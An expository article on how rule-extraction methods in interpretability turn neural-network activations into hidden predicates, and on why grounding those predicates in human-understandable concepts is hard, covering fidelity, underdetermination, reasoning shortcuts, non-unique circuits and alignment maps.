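# Translating a neural network's hidden predicates into terms people understand

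## What a hidden predicate is and what it means to translate one

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers, often millions or billions of them, adjusted during training. No programmer wrote the steps it uses to classify a tweet as angry or a tumour as malignant, and nobody can recover those steps by looking at the numbers. Interpretability researchers try to recover them by other means. In rule extraction, a branch of this research that dates back to the 1990s, they try to restate a network's behaviour as explicit rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the network gives that answer."

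In a large network, rules that reproduce the behaviour well tend to use conditions on internal activity, such as "neuron 489 is above its threshold". A reader learns nothing about tweets or tumours from such a condition until someone translates it into familiar terms. In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) gave a method for building such rules for networks that earlier methods could not handle, but they doubted that there is a general method for translating the conditions.

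### From an activation to a yes or a no

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron produces one number per input, its activation. $z_j(x)$ denotes the activation of neuron $j$ on input $x$, where $x$ may be a picture, a tweet or a row of blood values. A *unit* is anything in the network with one numerical output per input, such as a neuron, a channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter across an image), or a direction in a layer's activity that a later procedure has picked out. The definitions below use neurons but hold for any unit.

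Activations come in degrees, and logic needs a yes or a no. So one picks a threshold $t_j$ and records only whether the activation reaches it:

$$p_j(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_j(x) \ge t_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This $p_j$ is a hidden predicate. In logic, a predicate is a condition that a thing meets or fails, and "hidden" refers to the layers between input and output. Thresholding discards information, since an activation barely over the threshold and one ten times as high both count as true.

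A layer can hold hundreds or thousands of neurons, and any of them could take any threshold. NeuroLogic, the method of Geng and colleagues, chooses among them by a score that they call purity. Take a class $c$, such as "sad tweets". Let $X_c$ be the example inputs from that class and $X_{\neg c}$ all the others. The purity of a threshold $t$ for neuron $j$ is

$$\text{Purity}(t) = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : z_j(x) \ge t\}|}{|X_c|} + \frac{|\{x \in X_{\neg c} : z_j(x) < t\}|}{|X_{\neg c}|}$$

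or, in words, the share of class inputs at or above the threshold plus the share of other inputs below it. Suppose there are 50 sad tweets and 100 others. If 45 of the sad ones reach the threshold and 90 of the others stay under it, purity is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Lower the threshold until 49 sad tweets reach it, and perhaps only 60 of the others now stay under; purity drops to 0.98 + 0.60 = 1.58. NeuroLogic runs through the candidate thresholds in order and keeps the best. A threshold so low that every input passes scores exactly 1, so the best score for any neuron lies between 1 (no use for telling the class apart) and 2 (perfect separation). Statisticians will recognise purity minus one as Youden's index, a standard way of setting the cutoff of a medical test.

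The procedure repeats this for every neuron and every class, ranks the neurons by purity within each class, and keeps the top $k$ as that class's hidden predicates.

Two features of the purity score matter for translation. First, it weighs the two shares equally, however unequal the groups are. With 50 sad tweets among 10,000, the same purity of 1.8 would mean that 45 sad tweets and 995 others were above the threshold, so most tweets for which the predicate is true would not be sad. Second, purity compares activations only with class labels. A high score shows that the neuron's activity goes along with sadness, but not whether the neuron tracks the word "lost", a first-person complaint, a crying emoji, or some unnamed mixture. The score by itself supports only the description "something typical of sad tweets", which is circular in a rule for detecting sad tweets.

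### From predicates to a rule

With $m$ predicates for a class, every input yields a pattern of $m$ ones and zeros. NeuroLogic collects the patterns that occur among the class's own examples and turns each into a clause, a string of conditions with AND between them. OR then joins the clauses. Geng and colleagues illustrate this with four predicates and five inputs, whose patterns are (1,1,1,1), (1,1,1,0) twice, and (1,1,0,1) twice. Three distinct patterns give three clauses:

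$$(p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge p_3 \wedge p_4) \vee (p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge p_3 \wedge \neg p_4) \vee (p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge \neg p_3 \wedge p_4) \Rightarrow \text{Label}(x) = c$$

Here $\wedge$ is AND, $\vee$ is OR and $\neg$ is NOT. The left side simplifies to $p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge (p_3 \vee p_4)$, which is true when the first two predicates hold and at least one of the other two does.

A rule made this way covers every example of the class that went into it. It can also cover inputs from other classes, because the predicates are imperfect. It may miss new inputs, because fifteen predicates allow 32,768 patterns and the examples will show only a fraction of them. Geng and colleagues therefore treat the full list of clauses as a description, and use a decision-tree learner (an algorithm that picks a short series of yes-or-no questions) to reduce it to a smaller working rule set. For a network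 that sorts tweets by emotion, the smaller set has 114 clauses across four emotions and is right 80.58% of the time, compared with 80.59% for the network.

That near-tie is about accuracy, meaning agreement with the correct labels. Agreement with the *network* is a separate quantity, fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \Pr_x[\,\text{rule}(x) = \text{network}(x)\,]$$

If the rules are meant to explain the network, their fidelity (how often they agree with the network) matters, not their accuracy. Two classifiers that are each wrong on about 19.4% of tweets could be wrong on entirely different tweets, and would then disagree on nearly 39% of all tweets. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the rules follow the network's reasoning.

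Older methods mostly avoided the translation problem. They described each layer by rules over the layer below, then substituted downwards until only the raw inputs remained, so the finished rule was already about things like age or blood pressure. But the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and these methods rarely worked on more than very small networks. NeuroLogic can handle larger networks because it stops at a chosen layer and writes the rule there, but without the substitution down to the inputs, the rule's predicates still have to be translated.

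### Exact, and still unreadable

The shortened rule $p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge (p_3 \vee p_4)$ is precise and has only four conditions. Anyone with the network and the four thresholds can compute whether it holds for any input, and they will all get the same result. But a reader still can't tell from the rule what the network detects.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026) give a shorter example in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of work on networks' internal algorithms. In their example, an image shows a kitchen if unit 54 is active and unit 3 is not. In their view, people can't adequately understand this rule until someone labels the units. If unit 54 tracked stoves and unit 3 tracked beds, the rule would make sense immediately. If unit 54 tracked white tiles instead, the rule would make sense in a different way, and the network would probably mistake bathrooms for kitchens.

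Progress in extracting rules has not closed this gap. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) went further than NeuroLogic and replaced entire six-block language networks with circuits of predicates. The circuits include a logical stand-in for attention, the mechanism that combines information from different words. Every transition in a circuit is an OR of ANDs, and the final decision adds up whole-number votes. Each circuit accounts completely and exactly for its own decisions, but less well for those of the original network. On tweets sorted by emotion, the better of the two circuits for the network DistilGPT2 matched the network's answer 71.0% of the time.

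Li and colleagues read a decision off the circuit for the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", with a crying emoji, which the circuit classifies as "sadness". In the last block, 61 predicates are true. They pick the three that most strongly favor sadness over joy and name each by the words it groups together. One groups "exhausted" with "feel", "feeling" and "alone", another groups "cry" with "bad" and "lack", and the third groups "exhausted" with "heart", "miss" and "lost". These lists are far more informative than an index number, but they don't state what condition the words meet. For the third list, it could be emotional pain, longing, or just a tendency to turn up in sad tweets, and each guess implies a different verdict on a word that is not in the list. Li and colleagues call the circuit "readable by construction", which is fair for the way the predicates combine, but a reader still has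 to supply the meaning of each predicate.

Translating a hidden predicate $p_j$ is usually called *grounding* it. This means finding a condition $q$ on the input, stated in terms people understand, such that $q(x)$ and $p_j(x)$ are true of the same inputs as nearly as possible. Often $q$ is a concept, a condition that people can name and recognise, such as "has a beak". The condition must both match $p_j$ and be understandable, and it is easy to meet either requirement alone. Writing out all the arithmetic that leads from the input to neuron $j$ would match $p_j$ perfectly but wouldn't help anyone understand it. Everyone understands "sad-sounding", but it may match the predicate poorly.

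Fidelity applies to groundings as much as to rules, and errors in the groundings compound. If a clause has five predicates, each with a translation that is right on 95% of inputs, and the errors are independent, all five translations are right on only about 77% of inputs. A fidelity score for the untranslated rule does not measure these errors. For this reason, *LogicXGNN* (Geng et al., 2026), a follow-up for networks that take graphs as input, introduced "data-grounded fidelity", which scores an explanation in the final form that a person would see.

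### The problem as its authors put it

In the first version of their paper, from January 2025, Geng and colleagues wrote that "there is no universal solution" for grounding, because what counts as understandable terms or as domain knowledge is subjective. They added that images make the problem worse.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, drew on a dictionary entry for "interpret" and took the word to mean that a system can explain itself, or present what it does, "in understandable terms to a human". Their definition became a common starting point, but it doesn't specify what counts as "explain" or "understandable". They acknowledged this, and observed that much of the field's evaluation rested on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

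*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) proposes definitions of "explanations" and "understandable terms". Under these definitions, explanations should ideally be if-then rules or something that can be converted into them, and understandable terms should come from domain knowledge related to the task or from common knowledge. The survey also gives examples of terms that researchers use.

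| Field | What the network receives | Understandable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Pixels | Image patches; visual concepts (colours, materials, textures, parts, objects, scenes) |
| Language processing | Word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) | Words |
| Bioinformatics | Sequences, such as DNA | Motifs (short recurring patterns) |

A rule over hidden predicates meets only half of this definition. It is an explicit if-then rule, but its terms don't belong to anyone's domain knowledge. Its size is not the obstacle, since Zhang and colleagues are willing to call even the overwhelming source code of Linux interpretable, and likewise a very deep decision tree, provided that its inputs are interpretable. By that standard, a tree with thousands of branches over a patient's measurements is interpretable, while a rule with four conditions on neurons is not.

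The table also shows why appealing to domain knowledge doesn't guarantee that people will understand a translation, since that still depends on who is reading it. A biologist usually writes a motif as a grid that gives a weight for each of the four bases at each position in a short stretch of DNA. A geneticist can read this grid easily, but it may be no clearer than a neuron's index to the patient whose DNA is being analyzed.

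The later version of *NEUROLOGIC* drops the word "subjective". Geng and colleagues instead write that understandability depends on the task and the audience, which they give as a reason for keeping the rule-building part fixed and letting users plug in whatever grounding method suits them. They say that general strategies for grounding remain a challenge for the whole research community. The new wording is about as much of a concession as the old one, but it is more useful because a person can write down the task and the audience before starting.

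### What "subjective" can mean

The original word ran together at least three claims, and they call for different responses.

The right translation of a predicate depends on its audience, because people have different concepts. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the units into which a person groups information "cognitive chunks". A clinician may have a chunk for developmental diseases that includes both autism and ADHD, and an explanation for that clinician can use it as a single term. The same prediction may also need different wording for different readers. According to *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), clinicians typically want to inspect how each feature contributed, while patients need accessible language that does not alarm them. Even the same word can mean different things to different readers. Sanchez and Yu (2026) point out in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that "matrix"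 means a table of data to an engineer and part of a cell's surroundings to a biologist, and that "bias" means a property of an estimator to a statistician and a question of discrimination to a regulator. The statistician and the regulator would therefore understand a predicate labelled "high bias" differently.

The best translation also depends on the task, even for the same audience. A doctor may have seconds to read an explanation at a bedside but hours when doing research. Doshi-Velez and Kim list time as one task factor, along with whether the person wants the reason for one decision or the general pattern behind all of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science to reach a similar conclusion in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that what makes an explanation good depends on the interpreter's goals, and that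 finding a good one requires prior theoretical commitments, some of them the interpreter's own. They conclude that no general algorithm can find explanations that are optimal for all purposes. Their argument concerns explanations of networks in general and isn't a formal proof, but it supports the verdict of "no universal solution" without relying on the details of NeuroLogic.

**A matter of individual judgement.** Two cardiologists with the same training and task may disagree about whether a term is clear, or whether it fits what they are looking at. This is the everyday sense of "subjective", and researchers routinely measure such judgements. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) does so for the input features of models that work on tables of data, using questionnaire items such as "I can easily understand this feature". The ratings remain personal,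 but researchers can average them and report how much people differ.

The right translation of a predicate depends on the audience and task, but a translation can still be wrong, just as a translation of a Hungarian novel depends on the target language and can still contain mistakes. Once someone has specified "for cardiologists, to decide whether to override an alarm", whether a proposed term agrees with the predicate and whether cardiologists can use it are factual questions. No single translation serves everyone, and strictly, "no universal solution" means only that. Some dependence on individual judgement remains however fully the audience and task are specified, and the only way to find out how much is to ask people.

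### Why checking an AI system depends on the translation

An untranslated rule can still be useful. Li and colleagues estimate that their circuits would classify a text 180 to 420 times faster on a programmable chip than the original network does on a graphics processor, and the circuits can run there without names for their predicates. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that some systems, such as those that sort post by postal code, need no explanation, either because errors do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works.

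People need to translate hidden predicates when nobody can list in advance everything that would count as a failure. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that no list of test scenarios is complete for a complex task, and that a notion like fairness may be too abstract to encode fully. So people check whether the system's reasons are sound. An auditor, for example, might want to know whether a lending model treats home address as a stand-in for ethnicity. If the model's rule is $p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge (p_3 \vee p_4)$, the auditor has the complete logic but cannot answer the question without knowing whether $p_2$ amounts to "has a steady income" or "lives in one of these six districts". Sawant and Krejčí argue that training a language model on human feedback can produce good behaviour on the surface without guaranteeing anything about its reasoning, which is why they and others want to inspect the model's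 internals.

A wrong translation may do more damage than a missing one. An auditor who sees only $p_2$ knows that its meaning is still unknown, but one who reads "steady income" beside a predicate that actually tracks districts will sign off on the model. Sanchez and Yu call fragile interpretation methods counter-productive because they give people a mistaken picture of the model's reasoning and a false sense of security. They would have independent experts review interpretations blind, with deliberately wrong ones mixed in, so that a label isn't accepted just because it sounds plausible.

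## Why the network does not settle its own translation

Examining a network may not reveal a wrong translation, even though researchers can record any activation on any input and overwrite activations to see what changes further on. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine a science of the mind with this kind of access to brains. Many authors have long argued that such a science would still be far from explaining thought. Researchers can test that argument on artificial networks, where they nearly have this access and only computing time limits what they can observe and change.

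Philosophers call this difficulty underdetermination, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) takes the idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine and treats it as inherent in inference from finite evidence rather than as a failure of method. How much trouble it causes for translating hidden predicates depends on whether the translator holds fixed the inputs, the list of attributes, or the unit itself.

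### Counting the definitions that fit

Suppose somebody tests a predicate on photos and finds it true for every photo of a dog on grass and false for every photo with neither dog nor grass. "Dog", "grass", "dog and grass" and "dog or grass" all fit these results. Ten thousand more photos of dogs on lawns would not rule out any of the four, because they only repeat a combination already tested. A photo of a dog on a beach would rule out two, leaving "dog" and "dog or grass" if the predicate is true for it, or "grass" and "dog and grass" if it is false.

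With $k$ yes-or-no attributes there are $2^k$ combinations, and a definition amounts to a table that assigns true or false to each of them. That makes $2^{2^k}$ possible definitions. Every distinct combination that somebody observes fixes one entry of the table, so after $n$ distinct combinations the number of definitions that still fit perfectly is

$$2^{\,2^k - n}$$

For dog and grass, $k = 2$ and $n = 2$, which gives the four definitions above. With four attributes, such as dog, grass, daylight and collar, there are 16 combinations and 65,536 definitions. Observing six combinations leaves $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible definitions. Observing a seventh would leave 512, and all 16 are needed to leave only one. With 20 attributes there are over a million combinations, most of which will never appear in anyone's photo collection.

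The formula assumes that the predicate depends only on the listed attributes. If two photos have identical attributes and the predicate is true for only one of them, no definition using those attributes fits, and the translator has to add another. But adding an attribute can increase the number of definitions that fit. Suppose the photos cover all four combinations of dog and grass, "dog" is the only definition that fits, and every photo shows a daylight scene. Adding "daylight" to the list makes eight possible combinations, but the photos cover only four of them, so 16 definitions fit, including "dog in daylight".

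Access to the network helps because researchers can test it on pictures they make themselves, such as a dog on a beach, or on pictures with the grass painted out. Each new combination they test halves the list of possible translations. These interventions are the best reply to the counting argument, and they can answer it completely when the list of attributes is short. They work less well when there are too many combinations to try, or when some are impossible (no picture shows a crowd without people). A retouched picture may also differ from a real one in ways that affect the network.

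The other obvious reply, to prefer simple definitions, rules out nearly all of the 1,024, which are long lists of exceptions, but it can't decide between "dog" and "grass", which are equally short. How short a definition is also depends on the words one starts with. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a paper about the features that deep networks pick up, cites Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which means green before some time $t$ or blue after it. "Green" seems simpler, yet a speaker who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would define green as "grue before $t$, bleen afterwards", which is just as long as our definition of grue. Goodman concluded that the only reason to favour "green" is that it is entrenched in human practice. That may be reason enough between two people, but it is weaker evidence about a network, unless networks and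 people tend to converge on the same concepts.

### Right answers with the wrong meanings

Some sets of translations are wrong throughout but still give the right answers when they replace the predicates in the rule. For example, a rule's answer might be $a$ XOR $b$, which is true when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true. Swapping true and false in both predicates never changes this answer: if exactly one was true, exactly one still is, and if both had the same value, they still do. Someone who translated $a$ as "no dog" when it meant "dog", and made the same mistake with $b$, could therefore not discover the error from the rule's answers.

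*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which a neural network turns raw input into concepts and a fixed logical rule turns the concepts into an answer. People usually train such models on correct answers alone, since labels for the concepts are expensive. The model can then learn a "reasoning shortcut", where its answers are accurate and obey the rule but its concepts have the wrong meanings. In the paper's main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops the car every time, but gives a false explanation ("red light"). If somebody reuses its concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians.

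The designers of these models name the concepts first and hope that training attaches the right meanings. With NeuroLogic, Geng and colleagues instead start with the predicates that a trained network already has and look for names for them. In both cases, correct final answers are poor evidence that the names are right.

Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts exactly. Let $g$ be the true combination of concepts in an input, $\alpha(g)$ the combination that the network reports, and $\beta$ the rule. The number of shortcuts is the number of maps $\alpha$ that never change the answer, less one for the intended map:

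$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the data}\} - 1$$

With two bits there are four combinations and $4^4 = 256$ maps. The combinations 00 and 11 both give the answer false, so a map can send each of them to either one without changing the answer, which allows $2^2$ arrangements. The combinations 01 and 10 also share an answer and allow another $2^2$. So 16 maps keep every answer right, and 15 of them are shortcuts. In general, $M$ combinations that share an answer contribute a factor of $M^M$. The rule $p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge (p_3 \vee p_4)$ is true for three combinations and false for thirteen, so $3^3 \times 13^{13}$ maps, about eight quadrillion, preserve all its answers.

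The count assumes that the concepts determine the answer and that each input has definite concepts, and it includes only maps that the network can learn. Under these conditions, even infinitely many examples don't help if they contain the same combinations. The count is the number of *possible* wrong meanings. Marconato and colleagues say that it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications, although they occur in many benchmarks.

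### What it costs to remove a shortcut

The direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the answers. If the network reads each bit of the XOR separately, a single picture in which somebody has marked $a$ as true exposes the swap. Larger problems need more labels, because a flexible network can fit every combination of concepts that people have labelled and still get the others wrong. In the worst case, people must label every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no concept. Large pre-trained models can label the concepts more cheaply, but they introduce their own mistakes.

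Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that share concepts. Suppose a model learns to read handwritten digits from sums, and sees only a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. It may read the digits as 3, 6, 4 and 1 and still get both sums right. Adding a second task, whether the first digit is larger than the second, doesn't expose this misreading. Marconato and colleagues recommend adding the product instead and say that it leaves only the intended reading, but on these two examples a model that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 also gets both sums and both products right. Adding both the product and the comparison does rule out every other reading. So would two more sums, since 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the 5, and 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes the rest. Either way, people have to supply extra answers and find a task or an example that separates the candidate readings.

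Restrictions on the network's architecture need no extra labels. Making the network process each object separately reduces the 15 shortcuts for XOR to one, the full swap. This works for digits in separate boxes, but in a street scene someone must first separate the pedestrian from the traffic light, by hand or with software that makes errors. Marconato and colleagues list ten remedies and report results on real driving scenes for four, including labelled concepts. None of the four removed every shortcut.

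Researchers can also leave the shortcuts in place and look for them by training several models to the same accuracy and comparing their concepts. Where the models disagree, the answers did not fix the meaning. Five to ten models have been enough in practice when training pushes them to differ. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers did fix the meaning, since the models may all have made the same mistake.

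Grounding a hidden predicate amounts to renaming a concept after training. Marconato and colleagues warn that this may fail, because renaming recovers the intended concepts only if the network has learned them under other names. If one unit is active for both pedestrians and red lights, renaming it will not make it a pedestrian detector. But "pedestrian or red light" is still a correct translation for someone who wants to describe the network as it is.

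### Factors that the data do not single out

The early and influential paper *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) argues against expecting better methods of training without labels to make a network's units line up with people's concepts from the start. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each unit follows one factor behind the data, such as an object's size or brightness.

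Suppose images vary in size $s$ and brightness $b$, which are independent of each other and follow the same bell curve. Define two new factors:

$$u = \frac{s + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s - b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These are independent too, with the same bell curves, and every pair $(s, b)$ corresponds to exactly one pair $(u, v)$. A process that started from $u$ and $v$ could therefore produce the same images with the same frequencies. The images give no reason to prefer size and brightness to $u$ and $v$, even though changing $u$ alone alters both size and brightness. Locatello and colleagues proved that any two or more independent factors with a probability density, whether or not they follow bell curves, can be remixed like this in infinitely many ways, with every new factor depending on every old one. A method that uses only images can't distinguish these sets of factors, so disentangling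 one set leaves another entangled.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength (how hard training pushes towards separate factors) together explained 59%, and the random seed, which sets a training run's starting point, accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without using labels. When they chose settings using one score on one data set and tested them using a different score on another, the settings did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time.

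The theorem covers arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure which the right built-in preferences could exploit, and they want researchers to state those preferences openly. The theorem also still allows an existing unit to be translated. Given some pictures with known size and brightness, anyone could tell a unit that follows $s$ from one that follows $u$. But a network may well have units like $u$, for which people have no handy word, and nothing about the data would mark them as odd.

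### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation of a trained network meets the usual standards for a good explanation. They used networks small enough to check all the candidates, starting with one that computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. In it they found 85 perfect circuits, parts of the network that still give all the right answers when everything else is removed. They then looked for every way to assign a logic gate (AND, OR and so on) to each neuron in a circuit that was consistent with the neuron's activations. They found 45,543 such interpretations in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

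They also worked in the opposite direction, from a candidate algorithm to the neurons that might carry it out. They tested each match with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's activity on one input with activity copied from a run on a second input, then checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm to neurons that passed every time, including some for each algorithm.

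As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

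These counts overstate the problem for hidden predicates. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, which matters to someone asking where a computation happens but less to someone asking what neuron 489 detects. They also don't fix the threshold above which a neuron counts as on. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the threshold is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if it is between 1 and 2. A hidden predicate already includes a threshold, so its truth table is fixed on a network with four possible inputs. The neuron's role in the larger computation can still be ambiguous.

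It is less clear whether the problem carries over to large models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that do the same job in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and interpreted this as a sign that non-uniqueness isn't confined to toy networks. But the circuits were interchangeable, so they may be several views of one mechanism. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer, but less so when it was confident. This result is more encouraging than those from toy networks, and suggests that researchers should measure the number of rival explanations case by case.

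Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They are more sympathetic to the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls the network's behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes a related approach and counts equivalent interpretations as the same.

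### Translation maps that fit anything

So far the unit has been given, but often a learned procedure searches a layer's activity for one that matches some concept. This adds a choice that doesn't arise with single neurons. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a system that takes four yes-or-no inputs, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and reports whether those two results agree. One description of the system uses the variables "first pair matches" and "second pair matches". Another uses "first pair matches" and "the two results agree". Either pair of values can be worked out from the other, so the descriptions translate into each other without loss, provided that one also redescribes the interventions. Which variables the system "has" therefore depends on which operations one takes as basic.

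Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed how far this can go. They consider alignment maps, which re-encode a layer's activity so that parts of the new code stand for an algorithm's variables. If the map can be any reversible function, they proved, then *any* algorithm for a task fits *any* network that solves it, even under interchange interventions. The proof assumes that:

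- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- different inputs leave different traces in every layer;
- every layer can still produce every output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input produces a distinct pattern of activity in the network, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from that pattern and translate the pattern into the states the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation attributed to the network in the explanation.

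One test used Pythia models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Flexible maps reached 100% agreement with the chosen algorithm even on models that still had random weights and could not do the task at all. On small random networks for a yes-or-no task about matching inputs, the best maps reached over 80%. A perfect score in these tests is therefore worthless as evidence unless we know how flexible the map was.

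The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. One of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even their most flexible map was too small. More importantly, the learned maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. This fits Geiger and colleagues' view that questions about which maps to admit are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. The maps did generalise to unseen sentences with familiar names, so ordinary held-out examples are not a strict enough test.

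The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate a layer's activity but not scramble it. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps fitted the largest Pythia model poorly at first and nearly perfectly after training, about as well as the model did the task. They therefore lean towards linear maps but say they can't justify the preference formally. If a network encodes something non-linearly, a linear map will miss it. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear maps find features that combine causally unrelated parts of a network and behave like the variable the researcher had in mind. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations were less prone to this but failed on harder tasks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions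 does not establish where in the network each variable is represented.

### Subjective, or only undecided

Most of these cases don't show that translation is a matter of taste, because the competing translations have different implications for new inputs. "Dog" and "grass" may fit the same photos, but they imply different things about a dog on a beach, and at most one of them will turn out right. Similarly, in a lending model, "has a steady income" and "lives in one of these six districts" may pick out the same applicants in the test data. The choice between them remains undecided until someone tests the model on an applicant who has a steady income but lives outside those districts.

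Evidence about the network can't supply the list of attributes, the measure of simplicity or the limits on the map. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues more generally that when several explanations fit the data equally well, more data alone will not decide between them, and people have to add assumptions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that some of these assumptions depend on the interpreter's own concepts and goals. But the interpreter can write these assumptions down, and a second person who adopts the same vocabulary, map and test inputs can check the result, which makes it much less subjective than a private impression of what a neuron means.

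Some translations agree on every possible input. A triangle on a flat page has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so "equilateral" and "equiangular" are true of the same pictures. The network's intermediate steps might match one of them better, but a grounding only has to agree with the predicate on inputs, and both do. The choice is therefore up to the reader, and a carpenter who measures lengths may prefer a different word from a surveyor who measures angles.

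## Translating predicates into measured input features

When a network's input is a short list of measurements, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or the length and width of a petal, the features already have names and units, and anyone in the field knows how to measure them. Most of the vocabulary needed for translation therefore already exists, which makes tables of measurements the easiest case for grounding, though a translator still has several choices to make.

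### A neuron as a straight cut

A neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant $b$, the bias. In many networks it then replaces a negative total with zero. That last step cannot affect whether the total reaches a positive threshold $t$, so the predicate is

$$p(x) = 1 \iff W_1x_1 + W_2x_2 + \dots + W_dx_d + b \ge t$$

or $Wx + b \ge t$ for short. With two measurements, the points where both sides are equal form a straight line, and the predicate is true on one side of it. With three measurements the boundary is a plane, and with more it is the equivalent flat surface. Mathematicians call everything on one side of such a boundary a half-space.

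Suppose a neuron's predicate is "twice the petal length plus the petal width is at least 9 cm". A petal 4 cm long and 1 cm wide just passes, while a petal 3.5 cm long needs to be at least 2 cm wide. Each centimetre of missing length requires two more centimetres of width. Predicates in later layers don't have this simple form, because their neurons combine outputs that the earlier layer has cut off at zero. The regions of inputs that satisfy them can have many flat sides.

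### Three translations of the same predicate

In the first version of their paper, Geng and colleagues gave three ways to translate such a predicate. One is to leave it as an inequality over the measurements, which has perfect fidelity because it is the predicate itself with the features' names written in. Some readers, such as doctors and lenders, can use it directly because they already work with weighted sums in risk scores. But with 20 features and weights like −0.37, few people could say what kind of patient satisfies the inequality, and each weight is hard to interpret without the others.

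Another way is to use a shape that people in the field already know. Suppose botanists know that a species' measurements form a Gaussian cluster, which is a bell curve in several dimensions, with average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ (how much each measurement varies and how they vary together). The neuron's weighted sum then follows a bell curve too, and the predicate is true for this share of the species:

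$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{W\mu + b - t}{\sqrt{W\Sigma W^{\top}}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(a)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $a$. If the average plant is two standard deviations past the threshold, the predicate is true for about 97.7% of the species, and a botanist could reasonably translate it as "has the measurements of this species". This translation is easy to understand, but it covers only plants inside the cluster. A half-space extends without limit, so the predicate is also true for plants that look nothing like the species. The translation also fails if the botanists are wrong about the cluster's shape.

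The third way is to use boxes, with one range per feature, as in "petal length between 4 and 6 cm and petal width between 1 and 2 cm". People find ranges easy to check, and decision trees produce conditions of the same kind. But a box has sides parallel to the axes, so it can't express the trade-off between length and width. For the predicate above, the box "at least 4 cm long and at least 1 cm wide" contains only petals that pass, but it leaves out a petal 5 cm long and 0.5 cm wide, which also passes. Adding a second box, "at least 4.5 cm long", includes that petal. More boxes would follow the slanted boundary more closely, but each would make the translation longer.

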